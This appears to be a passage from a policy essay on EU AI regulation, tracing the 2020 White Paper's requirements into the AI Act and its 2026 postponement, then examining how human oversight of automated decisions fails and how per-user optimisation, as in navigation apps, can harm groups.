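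Kak and colleagues would also have ignored the sector and looked at a system's effects on individuals, groups or communities. They give the example of the Gale–Shapley algorithm, which matches two lists of preferences. Hospitals use it to assign new doctors without much controversy, but when New York City used it to assign pupils, people accused the algorithm of making school segregation worse. An assessment of each pupil's placement could miss this effect, because each pupil might get the best match available under the rules while schools across the city became more divided.

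The Commission's best defence is that companies need to know in advance whether a rule applies to them, and they can check a list of sectors more easily than they can assess an effect on a community. Kak and colleagues' evidence supports this a little. They report that a New York task force suggested exempting spreadsheets because they are ordinary, although governments have used them to automate harmful decisions. If officials struggle to decide whether a spreadsheet is risky, a small company will find it no easier to predict its effects on a community. But a list of uses rather than sectors would be nearly as clear, and it would cover the school algorithm once someone added that use.

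### From seven requirements to six

For high-risk systems, the Commission proposed six types of legal requirement. Developers would have to train systems on data broad and representative enough to avoid danger and unlawful discrimination. They would have to keep records of the data and of how they built and tested the system. They would also have to provide information about the system's purpose, limits and expected accuracy, and citizens would have to be told when they are dealing with a machine. Systems would have to be robust and accurate, produce reproducible results, and withstand attacks. Humans would have to oversee them, and the Commission described four possible forms of oversight. Remote biometric identification would have special rules, and the Commission promised a public debate on whether anything could justify its use in public places.

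The table matches the experts' seven requirements with these six as closely as the text allows.

| Expert group's requirement (2019) | Nearest legal requirement (2020) |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and accuracy; training data |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data; biometric identification |
| Transparency | Information; record-keeping |
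| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Training data |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None |
| Accountability | Record-keeping, along with checks before sale and redress in court |

The Commission explained part of this selection. After more than 350 organisations tested the experts' checklist in 2019, it concluded from their feedback that existing law already reflected several of the requirements but left gaps in many sectors on transparency, traceability and human oversight. (The EDPS disagreed, since data protection law covers all three wherever a system processes personal data.) But the Commission did not claim that existing law covered societal and environmental well-being.

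### What happened to society as a whole

The omission is surprising because the Commission said a good deal about society elsewhere in the White Paper. In the introduction, it wrote that AI's impact should be considered "not only from an individual perspective", and mentioned democracy, social rights and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It also called for attention to AI's environmental impact across the whole supply chain, including the resources used to train algorithms. It concluded that AI should be "a force for good in society".

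These aims become weaker in the practical proposals. In the part on investment, the Commission wrote that its plan with the member states "could also address" societal and environmental well-being. In the part on legal rules, it wrote one very ambitious sentence, that the new framework must ensure "socially, environmentally and economically optimal outcomes", but no requirement follows from it. When the Commission set out the main risks, it concentrated on fundamental rights, safety and liability, and proposed to judge the risk of each use by its effects on "the affected parties".

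There are three partial exceptions. The rule on representative training data would protect women and ethnic minorities as groups, since a system that works badly for a group harms many of its members at once. The Commission also recognised that facial recognition in public places can threaten freedom of assembly, which people exercise together. Finally, it wanted authorities to be able to investigate individual cases "but also to assess the impact on society", though they would have had no specific requirement to enforce if they found that impact harmful.

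In its rules on record-keeping, the Commission noted that people decide what goals an AI system should optimise for, and suggested that developers record these goals. If the law treated a video service as high-risk, an inspector could therefore have learned that its algorithm maximises viewing time. But none of the six requirements would have let the inspector object to that goal because of its effect on a community.

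It was fairly reasonable for the Commission to leave out a general duty to benefit society. It wanted to limit new rules to clearly identified problems with feasible solutions, and it is hard to see how a company could prove that its recruitment software is good for society. Other laws, such as those on competition or pollution, may be better suited to collective harms. But this is a poor defence for leaving out the environment, because a developer can measure and report the electricity it uses to train a model.

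The EDPS gave the example of a neighbourhood that could slowly become heavily policed if police used predictive software to decide where to patrol. No particular resident could easily show that the software discriminated against them, so laws that protect individuals might not help. The EDPS recommended that any AI law protect communities and society as well as individuals. It wanted risk assessments to consider the democratic process, the rule of law, general surveillance, the environment and concentrations of market power.

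The OECD adopted its five AI principles in May 2019. The EU was closely involved in drafting them, and the G20 endorsed them a month later. The first principle is inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, under which those who develop and use AI should aim to reduce inequality and protect the natural environment. Human-centred values and fairness come second, followed by transparency, robustness and accountability. The OECD therefore gave the collective aim more prominence than the Commission did. It could do so easily because its principles are a recommendation, with no fines for failing to follow them.

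### Are rights enough?

Sigfrids and colleagues accept that fundamental rights are necessary for human-centred AI but deny that they are sufficient for human flourishing or the common good. In European policy papers, they argue, governments have borrowed an idea from product design, where people are users, without adapting it to politics, where people are citizens. They also argue that governments have left "human-centric" so vague that officials don't know how to apply it, which makes it easy to cite ethics guidelines while changing nothing.

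The point about users applies less to the White Paper than to some other documents, because the Commission mostly wrote about citizens, consumers and affected parties. But it mainly offered them protection and information. The Commission wanted trade unions and employers to help shape AI at work, and it promised to consult "stakeholders" on how the rules would operate. It didn't propose giving people affected by a particular system any say in whether that system should be used.

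The objection about rights is stronger. Suppose a search engine starts answering questions about a town by summarising the local newspaper. It respects everyone's privacy, treats all users equally and gives accurate answers. Fewer people visit the newspaper's website, so the newspaper loses income and dismisses the reporter who covered the magistrates' court. The town has lost something valuable, but any resident would struggle to name a right that the search engine violated.

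However, individual rights can sometimes protect groups. In February 2020, two weeks before the White Paper appeared, a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to look for welfare fraud, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. Kak and colleagues cite SyRI as an example of AI with harmful collective effects. The court based its decision on the right to respect for private life, which belongs to individuals, but the ruling protected everyone in those neighbourhoods. A right can do this when the collective harm comes from something done to each person, but it does less when the harm is a side effect, as with the newspaper.

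Sigfrids and colleagues want governments to combine the perspectives of users, communities and society by including more people in public decisions. This would probably help officials notice the dismissed reporter, but they would still have to decide what to do if the town's residents prefer quick answers to a newspaper.

### Trustworthy or merely acceptable?

The Commission also proposed a voluntary label for AI systems that were not high-risk. Companies that met certain benchmarks could use it to signal that their products were "trustworthy". This comes close to equating trustworthiness with meeting a standard.

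Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, three Oxford researchers, make this criticism of the AI Act, arguing that the EU confuses trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. Regulators decide how much risk they will tolerate, then call systems within that limit trustworthy. After reviewing research on trust in public-sector AI, the researchers doubt that the policy will reliably lead citizens to trust the systems that deserve it.

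The welfare tool shows why the two can differ. Suppose that 95 per cent of claims are ordinary, and the tool decides 98 per cent of these correctly. The other 5 per cent involve an unusual final payslip, and it decides only 60 per cent of them correctly. Overall it is right about 96.1 per cent of the time:

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.961

A regulator might reasonably accept this, especially if the tool saves money and speeds up payments. But a warehouse worker whose payslip includes holiday pay would be unwise to rely on it, since it gets two in five claims like his wrong. If 2,500 of the 50,000 claims each year are unusual in this way, the tool would make 1,000 such mistakes. The regulator can accept that risk partly because people other than these claimants get the benefits.

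A low-risk system isn't necessarily trustworthy either. An app that recommends films based on what studios pay for placement may be harmless enough to leave unregulated, but its users have little reason to rely on its recommendations.

Acceptability is still useful under Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt's distinction, because no system is free of risk and regulators have to draw a line somewhere. They could set separate limits for groups such as people with unusual payslips, and stop calling whatever falls within the limits trustworthy. It would also help to give the people affected more information. The Commission wanted developers to state a system's expected accuracy, mainly for the organisations that use it, and added that this "may also be relevant" to affected parties. The warehouse worker would need the accuracy figure for claims like his rather than the average.

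### What entered the AI Act

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. According to Article 1, it is meant to improve the EU's internal market and spread the use of human-centric and trustworthy AI, while strongly protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The article lists democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among these rights. The Act's purpose therefore includes collective aims, but as things to protect while the use of AI spreads. The wording also stretches the idea of a right, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights treats environmental protection as a principle for EU policy rather than something an individual can claim.

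The recitals, which explain an EU law without imposing duties, are closer to the experts' ideas. According to *Recital 6*, AI should be a tool for people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being. *Recital 27* lists all seven of the 2019 requirements and describes them as non-binding.

The White Paper's critics got some of what they wanted. Legislators dropped the sector test. Under the Act, a system is high-risk if it is part of a product that needs an independent safety check, such as certain medical devices, or if it appears on a list of uses. The list includes deciding on public benefits and assigning pupils to schools, so it covers the welfare tool and New York's algorithm. The Act also bans some practices outright, as the EDPS had suggested.

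Public bodies must also carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they use most of the high-risk systems on the list. This duty, in Article 27, extends to private providers of public services and, according to Recital 96, to some banks and insurers. The city would have to describe how it will use the welfare tool, which people and groups the tool is likely to affect, how it might harm them, and what happens if it does. The recital suggests involving representatives of the people affected, but doesn't require it.

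Kak and colleagues had asked for more democratic assessments that help the public decide whether to use a system at all, with payment for community members who take part. Mantelero (2025), a scholar of data protection law, also wants these assessments to combine expert judgement with participation, and argues that the EU still needs a more coherent framework for them. National governments may be able to go further on their own. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article on public authorities' duties, interprets Article 27 as a minimum standard, unlike the duties of companies that supply high-risk systems, which are uniform across the EU and mostly serve the internal market. If this is right, a country could require its cities to consult claimants before buying a welfare tool.

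The Act treats societal and environmental well-being mostly as a voluntary matter. Under Article 95, the EU's AI Office and national governments help companies draw up codes of conduct, which can cover the 2019 guidelines and ways to reduce a system's environmental impact. SDIA, an alliance that campaigns for sustainable digital infrastructure, calls the binding environmental duties on AI companies "meager". The Act provides for technical standards on energy use, but a company can follow such a standard without having to keep its energy use below a limit.

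The one substantial exception is the set of rules legislators added for general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots, which the White Paper had not discussed. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines to include harm to society as a whole. Unlike any of the Commission's six requirements, this is a binding duty about a collective harm. It applies to only a few companies and requires them to prevent serious damage rather than serve a common good.

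### What the 2026 amendment postponed

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems on the list of uses, such as welfare and recruitment tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that need an independent safety check | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

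Legislators gave practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them, which made compliance more expensive than expected. These are real problems, since companies can hardly follow standards that haven't been written. But the delay leaves the people affected by these systems without the new protections for longer, and the Commission had originally argued that such protections would make people more willing to use AI.

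Some systems have longer to comply than the table shows. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the supplier can still sell new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If the city installs its welfare tool in the autumn of 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it could use the tool to refuse claims for almost three years before the requirements apply.

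The amendment also weakened the duty to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Organisations now only have to take measures to support this. The only change to the voluntary codes on the environment was one to help mid-sized companies.

Other changes made the law stricter. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The AI Office also gained the power to supervise AI within very large online platforms and search engines, which legislators justified partly by the "complex and large societal harms" that such services can cause. The duties for general-purpose models were not delayed.

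The rules delayed until December 2027 include the impact assessment and Article 14, which requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

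## How human oversight works and when it fails

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people review, correct, stop or constrain what an AI system does. The White Paper covered it in about half a page, mostly examples, and the AI Act later devoted an article to it. Lawmakers outside Europe also rely on it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the default safeguard in US policy on government AI, from the White House's national framework to new state laws that require human review.

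### Four forms of oversight

The European Commission held that AI can be human-centric only if people are appropriately involved in its high-risk uses. The degree of involvement would depend on the system's purpose and its effects on people. The Commission described four possible forms of oversight, which the table lists alongside the closest provisions of *Article 14*.

| Form | Commission's example (2020) | Closest match in Article 14 |
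|---|---|---|
| Approval before an output takes effect | Only a human may refuse an application for social security benefits | None in general, but two people must confirm a biometric match |
| Review afterwards | An AI system may refuse a credit card application, but a human must be able to review the refusal | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output |
| Live monitoring with a stop | Someone presses a stop button in a driverless car when they judge that it isn't safe | Overseers can monitor the system and bring it to a safe halt |
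| Limits set at the design stage | A driverless car stops when poor visibility may make its sensors unreliable | Suppliers build in oversight measures where this is technically feasible |

The last match is inexact, because the measures in Article 14 exist to help human overseers, and a car that stops itself in fog doesn't need an overseer.

Each form of oversight has a different weakness. Approval beforehand spares a claimant weeks without money, but it takes up a caseworker's time on every refusal. Review afterwards takes less staff time, but it only helps people who know they can ask for it. A stop button is useful only if someone is watching and can react in time, so it suits a car better than a system that sends refusal letters in batches. Built-in limits work even when nobody is watching, but only in situations that the developers foresaw.

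Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, without prescribing any one of these forms. Suppliers can build the measures in or specify them for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits well enough to spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use or follow that output, and stop the system.

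The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But national or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

The Commission gave refusing benefits as an example of a decision that only a human may make, but this did not become a general rule. Under Article 14, a city may let its welfare tool refuse claims and have staff step in later. EU data protection law is stricter in one respect, since it gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Boehm, Dimitrova and colleagues (2020), in *Comments to the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that this right may not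 apply when software produces a score and a human then makes the decision, even if the human always follows the score. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled in *Schufa*, a case on credit scores, that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

### What an overseer needs

A caseworker who reviews the welfare tool's refusals needs at least five things.

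| Need | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Information about the facts and rules behind a refusal, and how reliable the tool is on such claims | She can check that the letter is complete but not that it is right |
| Competence in both the benefit rules and the tool's usual mistakes | She doesn't notice that the tool has counted holiday pay as a monthly wage, or she "corrects" refusals that were right |
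| Time to open the payslip and, if necessary, ring the employer | She approves whatever is on the screen |
| Authority to change the decision herself | She finds the mistake, and the claimant still gets nothing |
| Freedom to disagree without harm to her career | She stops overturning refusals when her manager starts counting them |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar list, and treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. It recommends training overseers on cases the AI is known to have got wrong, and making sure overrides don't count against them when managers measure how many cases they finish.

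Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them "the necessary support". This covers most of the table, but the article doesn't mention time, which overseers often lack. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025), Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the university, told the Financial Times in February 2025 that overseers have many cases to get through on a tight schedule.

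The evidence on time pressure is not entirely clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathologists' work, AI advice improved performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases participants gave up a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though the experiment may have had too few such cases to detect a difference. It seemed to move participants' answers closer to the AI's wrong ones, which could make the resulting mistakes more serious.

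The most obvious kind of automation bias is giving up a right answer for a machine's wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a less obvious kind, which researchers know from aviation, where people overlook a problem because the automated system hasn't flagged it. How strong the bias is depends on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

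Article 14 only requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, and it makes suppliers responsible for this. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier argue that this focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address the bias's causes in design and context. For example, a supplier can put a warning on a caseworker's screen but doesn't set the caseworker's quota. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce.

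### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

A caseworker who has everything in the table can still make the results worse. In an invented example, a tool refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and she reviews every refusal. She corrects 60 per cent of the wrong refusals, which is 30, and misses the other 20. But she also overturns 8 per cent of the 950 correct refusals, which is 76, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 96.

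To generalise, let *e* be the tool's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects (the detection rate), and *f* the share of its right decisions that she overturns (the false-overturn rate). After the review, the error rate is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.076, so review does harm. This inequality is Campagner and colleagues' condition for a human-AI pair to beat the AI alone, written in terms of rates.

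Right refusals outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a small change in *f* matters more than a large change in *d*. Even if the caseworker caught every error, she would leave 76 wrong decisions, compared with 50 without review. At a detection rate of 60 per cent, she would break even only if she overturned no more than about 3.2 per cent of the right refusals. At her current rates, review reduces errors only when the tool is wrong more than 11.8 per cent of the time (*f* ÷ (*d* + *f*)).

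*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), a study of people who made hiring decisions with AI advice, argues that reviewers have less reason to pay attention as the advice improves. If so, *d* may fall along with *e*. The paper concludes that a firm might get the best joint performance from people and AI by choosing a worse AI than it could have bought.

The condition weights all errors equally, but they are seldom equally harmful. Here the caseworker's 30 corrections get money to people who are entitled to it, while her 76 mistakes pay people who aren't. If a wrongful refusal does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a wrongful payment (76 ÷ 30), her review is worth having even though it increases the number of errors. Many people would accept that ratio when the refused claimant can't pay the rent. But a city that accepts it could also set the tool to refuse fewer doubtful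 claims, which would be cheaper than reviewing all of them.

### Green's critique

Green first stated the problem in full in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting decisions that an algorithm makes alone, emphasising that officials may overrule the algorithm, and requiring that human involvement be "meaningful".

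Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the decision worse (the false-overturn problem). Second, and as a result, promising human oversight reassures the public about a faulty or controversial tool without fixing it, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the official who approved its decisions.

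Koulu (2020) complained in *Human Control over Automation* that EU policy documents ignored decades of research on the limits of human control. She cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the person who ends up with the blame. One test of whether the blame is fair, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls "tracing", is whether someone who understood the system's behaviour could have influenced it. By this test, it would often be unfair to blame a caseworker who has six minutes per file.

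The second flaw seems to me more serious because it applies even though some people are good overseers. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, mentions child welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's bad advice and operators who took over from autonomous cars in danger. But a policy that assumes oversight works gives an agency no reason to check whether its own staff can do the same.

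### What experiments on overseers found

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), the Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. It first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers against the clock and to play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. It then used the results to train AI models that recommended whom to hire or lend to. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

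Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair, with a fair model, a generic model or no AI to help them. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told participants with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
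| No AI | Participants favoured women | Participants favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | The bias remained |
| Generic AI | Participants favoured men | Participants favoured Germans |

The warning evidently wasn't enough, which is a problem for a legal duty that relies on awareness. Yet even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take an algorithm's advice *algorithm aversion*. The overseers rejected much of the useful advice, and some of the AI's bias still affected their choices.

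Thirteen participants later joined interviews and workshops. They generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also pointed out that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

In an experiment on race, people followed the AI much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men for interview. Two were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, all with equally good CVs, and the fifth lacked the qualifications. Without AI, or with an AI that showed no racial preference, people chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Some participants followed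 biased advice even though they thought it was poor or unimportant.

The AI may have had so much more influence here than in the European experiment because the CVs were equal. Participants had no good reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another, so the recommendation could decide their choice. Real shortlists also often contain candidates who are hard to choose between. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that 80 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said in one survey that they don't reject anyone without human review.

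Encouragingly, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured both missed errors and wrongly overturned answers. In the study, 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew the right answers. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts. In one table the AI's figure was right, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21 per cent of participants accepted it.

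A welfare office should expect the same pattern. A caseworker will notice two swapped digits on a payslip more readily than a misapplied rule about holiday pay, which is the kind of mistake a tool may repeat in thousands of claims.

Participants who were sceptical of AI judged the figures more accurately overall because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more right answers. Their advantage was partly due to the test, in which four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so a suspicious reviewer was usually right to object. In an office where the tool is right 95 per cent of the time, the same suspicion could easily do more harm than good.

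Another weakness of most of this evidence, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, is that research on oversight consists largely of controlled studies with artificial checking tasks, or of theory. In practice, experienced caseworkers can ask a colleague about an odd file and remember last month's mistakes. People's behaviour also changes over time, in ways a one-hour experiment would miss. A 2018 study by Stevenson, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, found that judges in Kentucky first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back towards their old habits.

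### Patterns that no single case reveals

Wilson and colleagues' experiment also shows why checking cases one at a time can miss discrimination. A participant who shortlisted two qualified white men and one qualified Black man made a defensible choice, and the bias was visible only to the researchers, who could compare 1,526 rounds.

A caseworker who reviews a tool's decisions one at a time can miss a difference in error rates between groups, however carefully she checks each file. Suppose the tool wrongly refuses 5 per cent of welfare claims from people born in the country and 8 per cent of claims from people born abroad. If she reviews 40 claims from each group, she will find about two wrong refusals in the first and three in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Across 5,000 claims from each group, there would be about 250 and 400 wrong refusals, a difference that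 chance could hardly explain.

Reviewers may also see only the cases that the software picks out. Boehm and colleagues describe how EU countries screen air passengers. Software compares each passenger's booking data with set criteria, and an official must review every match before anyone acts on it. But the official has no comparable view of the passengers the software did not flag. Boehm and colleagues therefore want an independent authority to review the criteria and training data regularly, and to have the power to demand changes.

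*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into three layers, using the example of software that transcribes job interviews and scores the applicants. The transcripts contain more mistakes for some applicants than for others. A recruiter can ignore the score and assess an applicant independently. A second group oversees the whole system and can switch off the scoring for everybody. A compliance team can also do this, and can propose ways to make the system fairer. The AI Act helps such teams by requiring deployers to monitor high-risk systems and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. But the logs would reveal the gap between claimants born in the country and those born abroad only if someone linked them to birthplace data and checked enough decisions to know which were wrong.

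### How defenders of oversight can reply

Designers may help overseers do better. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers had workshop participants check an automated exam-marking system and then sketch interfaces that would have helped. The researchers told participants that such systems are usually very good at their task, which makes the remaining errors hard to find.

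Interfaces affect what reviewers do, but sometimes they reduce one kind of mistake while increasing another. When Beck and colleagues required participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, participants rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but also overturned fewer right answers, and their accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent without the requirement. Such a requirement could suit a tool that is nearly always right, but would be a bad idea for one that often fails. Explanations don't always help either. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

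A more promising change is to send reviewers only the cases the tool is likely to get wrong. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 refusals involve unusual payslips, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. The caseworker from the earlier example reviews only those 100. She corrects 18 errors and adds about six, so the total falls from 50 to about 38. Reviewing all 1,000 took ten times the work and raised the total to 96. This approach depends on the city knowing which claims are risky, and it leaves the errors in ordinary claims uncorrected.

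Green doubts that better design will be enough and proposes *institutional* oversight in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight will work. Then the public would review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency couldn't adopt the algorithm without approval. The article in The Parliament Magazine makes a compatible proposal, that the law should require tests of human oversight.

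For the welfare tool, the city could give caseworkers a set of old claims with known answers, measure how many errors they catch and how many correct refusals they overturn, and publish both rates. The set would need many wrong refusals, because 200 ordinary cases would contain only about ten. But a test with so many errors might make caseworkers more alert than usual, so the city should keep checking samples of their real decisions afterwards.

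Institutional oversight puts the burden of proof in the right place, and it can deal with patterns across thousands of claims. But it is slower, and a council may approve a bad tool because it saves money. It also does little for a claimant whose payslip the tool has misread.

That claimant may want a person to look at her case regardless of how human review affects accuracy on average. *Better together* argues that human oversight contributes to fairness partly through accountability and empathy, and notes that the Court of Justice has linked fairness to human intervention in automated decisions. Koulu doubts human control in other respects, but she also links human agency to the legitimacy of legal decisions. On this view, the state owes people a decision that somebody can answer for, even if a machine would make slightly fewer mistakes.

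Like the argument from respect, this supports giving claimants a review they can take part in more than having a caseworker sign off every file. It therefore fits the Commission's credit card example better than its rule that only a human may refuse benefits, provided claimants know they can ask for a review and can afford to wait.

Review on request can also improve accuracy, because people the tool wrongly refuses are probably more likely to object than those it rightly refuses. If the caseworker catches 60 per cent of the wrong refusals they review and mistakenly overturns 8 per cent of the correct ones, review would reduce errors as long as more than about 12 per cent of objections were justified.

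## How serving each user can harm the group

An AI service can give every user the answer that is best for that user and still leave the users as a group worse off. Oversight and appeals help when a decision is wrong for somebody, but in this case a reviewer would find nothing to correct. Road traffic is the clearest example because the mathematics is simple and researchers have begun to test it in real cities.

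### Two roads to the station

The economist Arthur Pigou described the basic case in 1920, using carts instead of cars. According to *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013), Pigou used the example in an argument about taxes on certain industries, and dropped it after the economist Frank Knight criticised it. Transport economists revived the example in the 1950s, and later writers added the numbers.

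Suppose 1,000 people drive from a suburb to a station every morning. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, so it takes 6 minutes with 100 drivers and 1 hour with all 1,000. An app that gives each driver the fastest route will recommend the narrow road, because it is faster than the wide one unless all 1,000 drivers use it, and even then it is no slower. All the drivers therefore take the narrow road, and the trip takes each of them 1 hour.

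The average time in hours is

*x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1 = 1 − *x* + *x*²

The average journey time is lowest when *x* is one half. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and the other half an hour, so the average falls to 45 minutes and nobody is worse off than before.

But the even split doesn't last if drivers choose for themselves. Each extra driver on the narrow road delays everyone already there by 3.6 seconds (a thousandth of an hour). The table compares the time a driver saves by switching from the wide road with the total time the other drivers lose.

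| Drivers on the narrow road | Average time for all 1,000 | Gain to the next driver who switches | Total loss to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 48.75 minutes | 45 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 500 | 45 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 750 | 48.75 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 900 | 54.6 minutes | 6 minutes | 54 minutes |

The loss in the last column is an *externality*, a harm or benefit to others that a person doesn't take into account when making a choice. An app that looks only for each driver's fastest route doesn't account for this loss either.

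Drivers gain less by switching as the narrow road fills up, but the incentive is still strong at the best split. With 500 drivers on the narrow road, a driver on the wide road can halve her journey time by switching, and her gain almost exactly matches what the others lose. Her switch alone does almost no net harm, but the group is worse off when hundreds of other drivers switch for the same reason.

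The even split is also unfair, since half the drivers get all the benefit. An app could give each driver the narrow road on alternate days, so everyone averages 45 minutes. But a driver could still open a rival app on her slow days.

A toll equivalent to 30 minutes of travel would leave drivers no reason to prefer the narrow road once 500 are on it. Knight pointed out that a private owner of the road would set an efficient price without any tax, and with these numbers, the toll that raises the most money does produce the even split. But a driver on the narrow road then spends 30 minutes travelling and pays a toll worth another 30, so the owner takes the whole gain and no driver is better off than in the original jam. A city that charged the toll could return the money to drivers or spend it on buses.

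There is weak evidence that road charges limit congestion. ITS Digest's *INRIX* (2026) reports that congestion rose in 88 per cent of 290 US cities in 2025 but stayed flat in New York, probably in part because of the city's new congestion charge. New York's drivers still lost 102 hours each to congestion.

Advice that is good for each driver individually can even make every driver worse off, as the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968. Suppose there are two routes, each with a narrow stretch that takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers using it, and a wide stretch that always takes an hour. The two routes have these stretches in opposite orders. Drivers split evenly and take 90 minutes. Then an app shows them a short cut between the midpoints that takes almost no time and lets them use both narrow stretches. Everyone takes it, both narrow stretches fill up, and the journey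 takes 2 hours. No driver can save time by going back to an old route, because the wide stretch takes as long as the jammed narrow one.

### What navigation apps do to cities

In 2017, navigation apps helped drivers avoid congested highways by sending them through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) reports that this traffic jammed the narrow streets so badly that residents couldn't get out of their driveways.

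We can't infer the average effect of navigation apps from one town. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning rush hour in three Italian cities with routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom settings. They varied the share of drivers who followed an app's route from 0 to 100 per cent. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations to imitate imperfect knowledge. The table gives the results for heavy traffic.

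| City | Fall in the number of road segments in use when everyone follows the app | CO₂ emissions compared with no app |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | Lowest when 70–80% of drivers follow the app |
| Milan | 4–7% | 19–22% lower at full adoption with Google and TomTom, but Bing and Mapbox do best at 60–70% |
| Rome | 10–14% | Lowest at 20–70%, depending on the service, and up to 9% higher beyond that with four of the six |

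A navigation app that serves each driver helps at first, because its first users avoid traffic jams and leave more room for others. As more people follow the app, their routes converge. In Florence, major roads' share of emissions rose from about 18 to 36 per cent, which is bad for the people who live beside them. In Milan, however, emissions with some services kept falling as adoption rose to 100 per cent.

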